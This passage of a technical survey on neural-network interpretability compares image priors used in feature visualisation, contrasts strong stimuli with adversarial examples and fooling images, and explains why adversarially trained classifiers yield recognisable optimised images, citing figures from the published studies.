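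The content of the pictures is stronger evidence. Nothing in the sum of resolutions makes a volcano more likely, yet four independent runs for "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" all showed a plume and a landscape. When Fort and Whitaker replaced the description with the 512 numbers that CLIP computes from an existing picture, the ascent recovered that picture's main elements, layout and style.

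However, the written descriptions partly serve as a prior. In many runs, Fort and Whitaker also steered the image towards phrases such as "volumetric lighting" and away from "multiple exposure". They steered it away from "Optical Character Recognition" too, to stop the image from spelling out its subject in letters. A strong stimulus for CLIP may therefore contain the written name of a thing as well as, or instead of, the thing itself. Fort and Whitaker also don't have a complete theory of why the method avoids noise. The arithmetic above explains why it favours broad shapes, but not why those shapes form a recognisable scene.

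### Priors learned from photographs

A trained image generator supplies a much stronger prior. The generator that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 is a network G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image. Ascent changes the code and leaves the weights of both networks fixed:

h* = argmax_h [ S_c(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ ]

The gradient runs back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activity they cause in a late layer of CaffeNet. It was trained to match the original's pixels and features, and to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, would classify as real. One number in the code can affect the whole picture, so the pixels change together. When Nguyen and colleagues used codes from earlier layers, in which each number covers only a small area, they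 got repeated fragments instead of whole objects.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match an image to real photographs of a class instead of maximising a score. They record how strongly each feature detector responds at each position in 50 photographs, in several layers of the network. They sort each detector's responses by size, average the sorted lists over the photographs, and optimise an image until its own sorted lists match the averages. If a detector for eyes typically responds strongly at two positions and weakly elsewhere, an image covered in eyes would match badly, although it might get a very high class score. Sorting discards the positions, so the method has trouble with complicated layouts such as that of an ambulance.

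They compared the results for ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with those of three methods that do maximise a score, one of which, DeepInversion, also matches feature statistics. The table gives the share of images that ResNet50 and CLIP assigned to the intended class.

| Images | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' frequency method | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
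| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| ImageNet photographs | not given | 69% |

The low ResNet50 figure for MACO is surprising, because Fel and colleagues had found that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a similar network. The cause may be that MACO optimises random crops covering about a quarter of the image, and the network may respond quite differently to the whole image. The discrepancy is a reason to treat comparisons between methods with caution, especially when the developers of a rival method run them.

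VITAL's images are realistic, but they may not be strong stimuli. ResNet50 gave the VITAL tiger a class probability of 86.1%, against 86.3% for ImageNet tigers. For a Maltese dog the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Two classes are a small sample, and probabilities are a poor guide to logits, but one would expect this match from the method. In a map of ResNet50's late-layer features, VITAL's dogs also lay in the middle of the real dogs of their breeds, so they are typical in the sense of being central rather than scoring highest. A related method, Prototype Generation, also aims for natural activity inside the network.

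The most recent methods use diffusion models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt for a fixed diffusion model and, when the target is a class, maximises the logarithm of that class's probability. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the numerical form of the prompt for a diffusion model called FLUX, and targets an internal channel of a classifier rather than a class. It first recombines the classifier's channels so that each responds to something more distinct. It then maximises a channel's "purity", which is its peak response divided by the length of the vector of all channels' responses at that position.

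ProDG starts each prompt from the class name whose generated pictures had the highest purity, and a penalty keeps the prompt close to that name. FLUX can therefore draw a recognisable object before the optimisation begins. Borycki and colleagues call the method data-free because it needs no photographs from the classifier's training set. But FLUX was itself trained on images, and they acknowledge that the method may fail on concepts outside FLUX's range.

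### Classifier or prior?

When an optimised image shows a goldfish with fins, the fins may be there because the classifier responds to them or because the prior favours images of fish with fins. Fel and colleagues consider the two contributions impossible to separate when the prior is a trained generator.

Weak priors are easier to account for. A smoothness penalty, a random shift or a fixed set of magnitudes can contribute even areas, soft edges and a natural balance of coarse and fine detail. None of them can contribute a beak, so if one appears, the information must have come from the network, or from the starting image if that was a photograph. A generator trained on photographs can contribute a beak and whatever usually surrounds a bird. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in an image optimised for "lawn mower" makes it more likely that the network has learned to use grass as context.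 This inference would be sound with a weak prior, but it is less secure with theirs because the generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers often stand on grass.

Even a weak prior can mislead by removing features the network uses. For example, a smoothness penalty suppresses fine texture, which the network may rely on. Fel and colleagues concede that an image may need an unnatural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, one that the network uses although it is unrelated to the class. Their own method rules out such images by design. Omitting the prior is not a neutral choice either, because the resulting image is faithful to the score but unreadable.

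A classifier's output reveals little about where the features in an optimised image came from. When Görgün and colleagues contaminated VITAL's reference photographs with up to 20 images from other classes, the share of results that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 47%, but ResNet50 still classified more than 99% as intended. Even with clean photographs, matching the network's responses to them can add features that the classifier doesn't use in its decision. VITAL's ordinary image for "agaric" shows a whole mushroom, but when Görgün and colleagues weighted each response by its estimated contribution to the decision, the image showed mainly the cap.

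Nguyen and colleagues tested the generator by keeping it fixed and changing the classifier. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. For the first network's altered classes they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. The images generated for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator can produce unnatural images when the classifier responds strongly to them, and it does not determine everything in the picture.

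This control shows that the generator can express overall structure that a classifier has learned, but not that ordinary classifiers have learned such structure. Each network in the control had to tell an intact goldfish from a shuffled one, which forced it to learn how the parts fit together. An ordinary ImageNet network has no such task. Nguyen and colleagues also compared networks of different quality. One network, trained on a tenth of the photographs, classified only 20% of new images correctly. Its optimised images were worse than those of a good network but still recognisable. The classifier therefore affects the quality of the images, but the generator can apparently make up for much of what a poor classifier lacks.

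A fuller control would vary the classifier and the prior separately. The easiest step is to run the prior with no classifier. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses images drawn freely from a diffusion model as this baseline, and the optimised images move further from it as the target activation rises. The paper also tests a narrower prior with the same classifier, which gave noticeably worse explanations, and concludes that any explanation holds only relative to the prior behind it. Features that recur under very different priors are more likely to come from the classifier. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) compares images made with a face generator to images made without one, and concludes that the two sets support each other. When the target unit was damaged badly enough, however, ascent with the generator could no longer move away from the generator's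 average face, so a plausible face can appear even when the classifier contributes nothing.

An untrained network with the same prior would be another useful comparison. Its "goldfish" output has no connection with goldfish, so any fish in the picture would have to come from the prior. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) reconstructed pictures from the internal activity of a network with random weights, and the results were better than with trained weights. They also imitated natural textures by matching feature statistics, almost as well as with trained weights. Both tasks start from the features of a real image, so the results aren't direct evidence about maximising a class score. But VITAL also matches the feature statistics of real images, so some of its realism might survive if ResNet50's weights were random.

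The last control is to edit the finished image, for example by replacing the grass in a lawn mower image with bare soil. If the lawn mower logit stays the same, it didn't depend on the grass, which the generator probably supplied. If the logit falls, the network does use the grass in that picture, even if the generator introduced it. The replacement has to look natural, because a grey patch could lower the logit even if the network doesn't use the grass.

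## How does a strong stimulus differ from an adversarial example?

Adversarial examples and strong stimuli usually both come from following a gradient with respect to the pixels. But the network must misclassify an input for it to be an adversarial example, whereas a strong stimulus must get a very high score for a class, whether or not that label is wrong.

### A small change and a wrong label

Let F(x) be the class with the highest logit for an image x, and let y(x) be the image's correct class, which usually means the class people would give it. Take a photograph x that the network classifies correctly. An image x′ is an adversarial example made from x if

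‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and F(x′) ≠ y(x′) = y(x)

The first condition limits the size of the change to ε. Researchers often measure it by the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 0.01, no pixel value may change by more than 1% of the range from black to white. The second condition requires the network to mislabel a picture that still shows the same thing. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) uses a similar definition, in which an "oracle" representing a human observer supplies the correct class.

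Few experiments can ask a person about every altered image, so researchers use simpler tests. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the tests by what they compare the new label with:

- Prediction change: F(x′) ≠ F(x), so the network's label has changed.
- Corrupted instance: F(x′) ≠ y(x), so the new label is wrong for the original image.
- Error region: F(x′) ≠ y(x′), so the new label is wrong for the altered image.

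The three tests give the same result when the network classified the original correctly and the change is too small to affect what the picture shows. After a larger change, their results can differ, and only the error-region test still guarantees that the network has made a mistake. Its drawback, according to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), is that altered images usually have no labels to check against. If the limit ε is small enough, however, researchers can assume that the correct class has stayed the same.

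The change that makes an input adversarial doesn't have to be invisible, though many descriptions suggest it does. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the definition requires the input to cause a mistake. If it also required that people not notice the change, no adversarial example could ever fool a person.

### The same gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They chose a wrong class l for an image x and looked for the smallest change r such that the network assigns x + r to l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised

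c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

with a standard gradient-based optimiser, and searched for a suitable value of c. The loss is the one used in training, which for a softmax classifier is −log p(l | x + r). Minimising the expression is therefore the same as maximising

log p(l | x + r) − c‖r‖

The objective Szegedy and colleagues used to find adversarial examples is almost the same as the one Simonyan and colleagues used that year to make class images, S_c(x) − λ‖x‖². Both reward a class score and penalise distance, but Simonyan and colleagues measured distance from the average training picture, while Szegedy and colleagues measured it from one particular photograph. The only other differences are that Simonyan and colleagues used a logit instead of a log probability and squared the distance.

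Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried. With an average distortion of 0.0065, they made AlexNet label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change, which the gradient supplies, therefore matters far more than its size.

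| | Adversarial example | Strong stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An image the network classifies correctly | Noise, plain grey or any image |
| Limit on change | A fixed bound, or the smallest change that works | Only the legal pixel range and any image prior |
| Objective | Cross the boundary into a wrong class | Go deep into the region of a chosen class |
| Stopping rule | The label changes, or the change reaches the bound | The score passes a threshold or stops rising |
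| Correct label | Needed to establish the error | Not needed |
| What success shows | The network makes a mistake near this image | Some input scores higher for the class than natural examples do |

The objectives overlap more than the table suggests. Szegedy and colleagues aimed for the decision boundary, but according to the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), attacks often aim for a highly confident misclassification far past it. Such an attack has the same objective as a strong stimulus but, like other adversarial attacks, limits how far the input can move from the original.

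### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that applies to both kinds of image. Suppose a score is linear, with n weights whose average size is m. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

ε × m × n

The largest change to any pixel is still ε, however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with their number. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They turned the idea into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which adds

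η = ε sign(∇_x J)

to the image. J is the training loss for the correct class, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.

A linear example shows how close a strong stimulus can be to a photograph of something else. Suppose a linear classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and takes 10,000 pixel values, and the weights in the difference between the cat and dog logits have an average size of 0.01. A dog photograph starts with a cat logit 5 below its dog logit. Ignoring pixels already near the ends of their range, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that favours cat gives cat a lead of 100ε − 5. The image reaches the decision boundary at ε = 0.05, and its cat probability is 99.3% at ε = 0.1. If no real cat photograph has a lead above 10, the altered dog photograph has a larger lead than any of them at ε = 0.16. With 150,528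 pixel values and the same average weight, a shift of about 0.011 would be enough, and the resulting image would be both an adversarial example and a strong stimulus.

Real networks can also become very confident after tiny changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (recounted in Buckner, 2020, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*). On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. These confidence figures are probabilities, so they don't show whether the logits were higher than those of natural examples.

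*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. The networks in question consist of many linear pieces joined together, and a straight line through the cube of possible images passes from one piece to the next. The paper reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. It concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. This rules out strict linearity near an image, but a score could still rise almost steadily if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues' plot for an image of the digit 4 is consistent with that. As ε increased, the logits followed long, nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range.

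In the same plot, moving a normal digit in a single direction turned it first into an adversarial example and then into an unreadable pattern with extreme scores, something like a strong stimulus.

### Fooling images and rubbish

A fooling image is one that people can't recognise but a network assigns to a class with high confidence. The term comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which describes three ways to make such images. Two use an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one at random and alters it, and the altered image replaces the best one for any class where it scores higher. In one version, each pixel value mutates independently, which produces static. In the other, a small evolving network computes the colour at each position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.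 The third method is gradient ascent on a class probability, starting from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise.

Their MNIST network gave evolved images of every digit 99.99% confidence within 50 generations. A larger network trained on ImageNet, closely modelled on AlexNet, was harder to fool by evolution:

| Images shown to the ImageNet network | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Evolved pixel by pixel, 20,000 generations | 21.6% |
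| Evolved as regular patterns, 5,000 generations | 88.1% |
| All validation photographs | 60.3% |
| Correctly classified validation photographs | 86.7% |

Even the pixel-by-pixel method reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The researchers stopped gradient ascent when it reached 99.99%, and the results were mostly unrecognisable.

The network thus classifies the typical evolved pattern with about as much confidence as a correctly classified photograph, but not clearly more. Nguyen and colleagues optimised and reported probabilities, so we can't tell how many of their images would count as strong stimuli by logit. Using probabilities may also explain why cats and dogs were hard to evolve. ImageNet has many breeds, and the researchers suggest that a pattern resembling one spaniel tends to raise the scores of other spaniels too. They also suggest that the many training pictures of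 cats and dogs may have made the network harder to fool on those classes.

Many of the patterns contain recognisable hints of their class. The starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class, not a whole object. When they erased some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had contributed to it.

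They then tried to prevent fooling by retraining the networks with an added class for fooling images. On MNIST, evolution still produced images that fooled each new network, even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. But the retrained network may mainly have learned to recognise the pattern generator's style, since it also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator to the fooling class.

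Goodfellow and colleagues call such inputs "rubbish class examples", meaning that a person would place them in none of the classes. They argue that finding one takes hardly any searching. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a deep MNIST network and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The linear explanation accounts for this, because a linear score becomes more extreme with distance from the training data.

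The figure overstates how badly the network handles possible pictures. MNIST pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but about two thirds of the random values in this test fall outside that range. The samples are therefore not possible pictures, and a score that grows with distance tends to be higher for them.

Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from random noise to make an image that the network would assign to a chosen class. On CIFAR-10 this succeeded in 75.3% of attempts on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They conclude that the geometric structure in Nguyen and colleagues' patterns came from the search method and isn't needed to get the chosen class. As with trained image generators, it is hard to separate the classifier's contribution from the prior's, although the hints of stitching and starfish in the patterns must come partly from the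 network.

Radial basis function networks, a different kind of classifier, support their account. In these networks, confidence is high only near a stored centre and falls in every direction away from it. One such network made no errors on the noise. The highest-scoring input is also the central one, so a strong stimulus would be typical in both senses. But these networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues had trouble training deeper versions.

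### Cases that test the distinction

The simplest test of the difference is to alter a cat photograph so that the network gives it a higher cat score. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) use the standard adversarial method, but lower the loss for the correct class instead of raising it. They optimise a patch for each class by pasting it at random positions and angles onto photographs of that class. On ImageNet, a patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 26.3%. On pictures degraded by blur, noise and similar faults, a patch of the same size raised accuracy by 31.7 percentage points on average, even though the optimisation had used no such faults.

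An image that the network classifies correctly both before and after the change isn't adversarial under any of the three tests, however high its score. If a patch corrects a mistake, the prediction-change test counts the image as adversarial because the predicted label has changed. This is a good reason not to use that test when the network may have misclassified the original image.

It is harder to say whether noise optimised to score 99% "cat" is an adversarial example. The noise has no correct class on the network's list, and the paper on time-limited humans notes that defining the true class is philosophically difficult for an image that isn't a picture of a real object. The oracle definition excludes noise, since it covers only natural images from the relevant domain. If the correct answer is "none of these", though, every label an ordinary classifier can give is an error. Buckner treats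 rubbish images as one type of adversarial example. But if the noise had no correct class before the optimisation, the gradient ascent only made a meaningless answer more confident and did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Suppose someone changes a dog photograph, with no limit on the size of the change, until people see a cat and the network labels it "cat". Under the prediction-change test, the attacker succeeds because the label has changed. Under the corrupted-instance test, the attacker succeeds because the label is wrong for the original picture. Only the error-region test gives the sensible result, that the network is right. The image stops being an error when people start to see a cat, and nothing in the network's scores marks that point. With an ordinary network and no prior, the point may never come, since the cat score can keep rising while people still see a dog covered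 in static.

The adversarial patch makes an error by adding an object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a sticker so that a classifier would report "toaster" whatever else was in the picture. Their objective is

p̂ = argmax_p E[log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A pastes the patch p onto the image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation, and E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. In their demonstration, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the printed sticker on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99%.

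If the banana is the correct answer, the network misclassifies the photograph with the sticker, but the sticker itself resembles a strong stimulus. Brown and colleagues placed no limit on its colours and optimised it to outweigh everything around it. They describe such patches as "much more salient than objects in the real world". As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective at the same sizes. Xiao and Kreiman's test for a super stimulus is similar, but it uses a million photographs instead of one toaster and compares logits instead of success rates.

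Researchers dispute whether salience explains the patch's effect. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes the claim that the patch becomes the most salient feature as invalidated. It contrasts the patch with LaVAN, a smaller visible patch that is similarly effective, whose developers focused on model weaknesses that lead to errors. The toaster patch works whichever explanation is right. But if it exploits a weakness, it need not contain much of what the network associates with toasters, and so may be weaker evidence about that class.

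Salman and colleagues' tiger patch helps the network recognise tigers, but the same patch on a photograph of a bus might well produce the label "tiger". If so, the unchanged patch would reinforce a correct answer in one picture and cause an error in the other, which complicates the distinction between strong stimuli and adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019) goes further than an attack requires. In the paper's ordinary attack, the program lowers the correct class's probability until another class overtakes it, then shrinks the change to the image as far as it can. For an explanation, the program instead follows the gradient of a chosen class's probability until the change reaches a set size. It then alternates between shrinking the change and raising the probability,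 to get the greatest effect for that size. The chosen class can be any class, including the correct one.

When a photograph of a sandwich was optimised towards "donut", a hole appeared where the bun had a wrinkle. Optimising the same photograph towards "sandwich" added visible filling and the beginnings of lettuce. When a picture of a cat was optimised towards "cat", its body became blacker and its face almost vanished. The network classified the picture correctly both before and after the change, but few people would call the result a better cat. Woods and colleagues suggest that the face was too small in the picture for the network to recognise.

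These examples come from networks that Woods and colleagues had trained to resist small changes. On an ordinary network, the same procedure produced static. Their method keeps the limit on distance but doesn't require a wrong label, so the results share features with both columns of the table.

### One scale or two kinds?

Researchers have had a similar argument about counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to an input that would have altered a decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that they would have succeeded with a salary 5,000 euros higher. The same optimisation problem can produce either a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) calls the two formally equivalent and argues that they seem different because people understand the meaning of a change in salary but not of a change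 in thousands of pixel values. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses a thought experiment to distinguish the two concepts. If a classifier gave the correct label to every image that has one, it would still be possible to take a handwritten 3 and find a similar image that the classifier labels 9. That image would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the label would be correct. The two concepts therefore differ, even though they share an optimisation method.

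The definitions of a strong stimulus and an adversarial example differ in kind, and an image can meet either one without the other. A classifier that labelled every image correctly would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have logits, and an exaggerated cat could have a higher cat logit than any photograph of a cat. Conversely, an image that Szegedy and colleagues' method has pushed just over a decision boundary is misclassified, but the wrong class's logit is only slightly higher than the next highest and may be quite ordinary.

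The case for a single scale rests on how people make the images. One objective covers most of the methods so far:

log p(c | x) − λ‖x − x₀‖ + β log p(x)

Here x₀ is the starting image, λ sets the penalty for moving away from it, and β is the weight of the image prior. A high λ keeps the result near the starting photograph, as in an adversarial attack. With λ = 0, the ascent can move any distance from x₀ to raise the score, and β determines whether the result looks like noise or like a picture. Both weights can vary continuously. Brown and colleagues, for example, also made disguised patches by requiring the sticker to stay close to a chosen starting pattern, which amounts to restoring the distance limit.

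The prior has a similar gradual effect on adversarial examples. "Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" reports that those optimised over more networks and viewpoints sometimes look more meaningful to people. Fort and Whitaker also optimised over several models and many shifted copies of the image to get readable pictures from CLIP.

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* puts Szegedy and colleagues at one end of a scale, looking for the smallest change that alters the class, and Nguyen and colleagues at the other, looking for the largest change that doesn't. The second description doesn't quite fit. Nguyen and colleagues started from noise or an average picture and moved towards a class, so they had no original class to preserve.

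In terms of method, both the dog that becomes a cat and the explanations by Woods and colleagues support the single scale, because the same gradient produces small and large changes, with no natural place to stop. The cat pushed to a higher cat score supports a difference in kind, because no amount of movement in that direction creates an error. The patch shows that one picture can contain both an error and a strong stimulus, which makes sense if the two are independent properties but not if they are opposite ends of a scale. The noise case depends on whether "none of these" counts as a correct answer.

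The size of a change also doesn't show whether an image is a strong stimulus, which depends on how its score compares with the scores of natural examples. In the linear example, a change of about 0.011 per pixel value was enough to beat every cat photograph, and a high-dimensional network might need even less, perhaps partly because networks use features people don't notice. Calling an image adversarial requires a correct answer to compare with the network's. Bladon and Bent's "adversarial super-stimuli" for the brain-activity model TRIBE v2 meet the requirement for a strong stimulus but not for an adversarial example, because someone would have to scan the brains of people looking at the images to find out whether the model's predictions were wrong.

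## Why do adversarially trained networks give recognisable exemplars?

Changing the network can make its optimised images recognisable without any learned image prior. The main way to do this is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against it. Plain gradient ascent on the resulting robust network often produces an image that looks like the class, instead of the static that an ordinary network gives. The several explanations for this differ on what that static consists of.

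### Training against an attack

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes of at most ε to each pixel value. The inner maximum is the loss after the most damaging allowed change to each image. The outer minimum is over the weights, which training adjusts to lower that worst-case loss.

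Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original. After several steps, the program uses the altered images to update the weights, then moves on to the next batch. PGD could miss changes that raise the loss much more than the ones it finds. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, so if such changes exist, they are hard to find by following gradients.

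Goodfellow and colleagues' linear calculation shows that tiny changes add up over thousands of pixels. Adversarial training therefore discourages a network from relying on patterns that spread weak evidence over that many pixels.

### Images from robust networks

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For ordinary networks the gradient looked like noise. For adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other visible features, even though it had only been scaled and clipped. They then ran PGD from test photographs, allowing much larger changes than in training. For a set of broad ImageNet categories, they raised the limit on the length of the change from 1 to 40. The ordinary network's images still looked like noisy copies of the originals, but the robust networks' images often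 looked like members of another class.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same effect to generate images from scratch. For each dataset they trained one robust ResNet-50 and followed this procedure:

1. Calculate the average of a class's training images and how their pixel values vary together, and fit a bell-shaped distribution to them. For ImageNet, do this at a quarter of the width and height.
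2. Draw a random image from the distribution and, for ImageNet, enlarge it. This is the starting image.
3. Take 60 PGD steps that lower the loss for the class, while staying within a distance of 40 of the starting image (30 for CIFAR-10).

A distance of 40, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, would change each by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit during training was 3, or about 0.008 per value.

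The procedure uses no image generator, smoothing or random shifts. The starting image is still a weak prior, since it supplies colours and a rough layout typical of the class, though it is unlikely to supply an eye or a beak.

Santurkar and colleagues measured quality by the Inception Score. A separate classifier, Inception, labels the generated images, and the score is high if Inception is confident about each image and gives many different labels across the set. The highest possible score is the number of classes. BigGAN and WGAN-GP, in the table, are generators trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

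| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN, the best generator of the time. But it did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so Inception gives them confident labels. Confident classification raises the Inception Score and is also what makes an image a strong stimulus, so a high score is poor evidence that the images are realistic. The network used to generate the ImageNet images classified only 45% of photographs correctly.

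*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares robust and ordinary classifiers while holding more of the method constant. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture step by step, and a classifier's gradient can steer each step towards a class. With the same random seed and class label, a robust classifier led to better images than an ordinary one. The robust gradient seems to carry more usable information about the class, even when the diffusion model already provides a strong prior.

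### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the static to the training data. Applied to optimised images, their argument runs as follows:

1. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not people can see it.
2. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse.
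3. Ordinary networks use these patterns, so ascent on their scores adds them, and people see static.
4. Adversarial training makes such patterns useless, because the attack reverses them at every step.
5. The remaining patterns survive small changes and are mostly ones people can see, so ascent on a robust network draws visible features.

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f(x) that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes whichever allowed change to each image lowers y·f(x) the most. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

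Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem shows how such features can dominate. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label reduces this accuracy to about 0.1%. Adversarial training leads to a classifier that uses only the first feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Ascent on this classifier changes that one feature a lot, rather than changing 10,000 weak features slightly.

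The main evidence that real photographs contain such patterns is an experiment with apparently wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10 training images, changed each one slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it as that class. A person looking at the new training set would see, for example, dogs labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

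| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Visible traces of the new class that the attack added might explain a little of the 63.3%. They are a less plausible explanation for the 43.7%, because the visible features in that set consistently pointed to the wrong class. The invisible changes must have carried information that also holds for real photographs.

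In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from a random training image and optimised it until the activity it produced in the network's last layer before the logits matched that produced by a different photograph. With an ordinary network, the result tended to look more like the starting image than like the photograph. With a robust network, the optimised images gained enough of the photographs' robust features that a new network trained on them in the ordinary way became fairly robust.

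They also derive the better-aligned gradient that robust training gives in a simple model of two bell-shaped classes. Suppose the classes have means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the two features have variances 1 and 0.01. Both features are equally informative, since the class means lie one standard deviation from zero on each. But the best ordinary classifier has a gradient proportional to (1, 10), which points almost entirely along the second feature, even though the classes hardly differ there in absolute terms. Robust training acts as if every feature had extra variance. For one strength of attack, their formula gives a gradient proportional to about (0.84, 0.73), which is much closer to the line joining the means.

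Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument, because a feature can resist small pixel changes without belonging to the object. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust network to tell horses from zebras, it appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and ascent from a zebra photograph did not produce a convincing horse. Step 2 is also disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns are useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

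### Changes that leave the set of natural images

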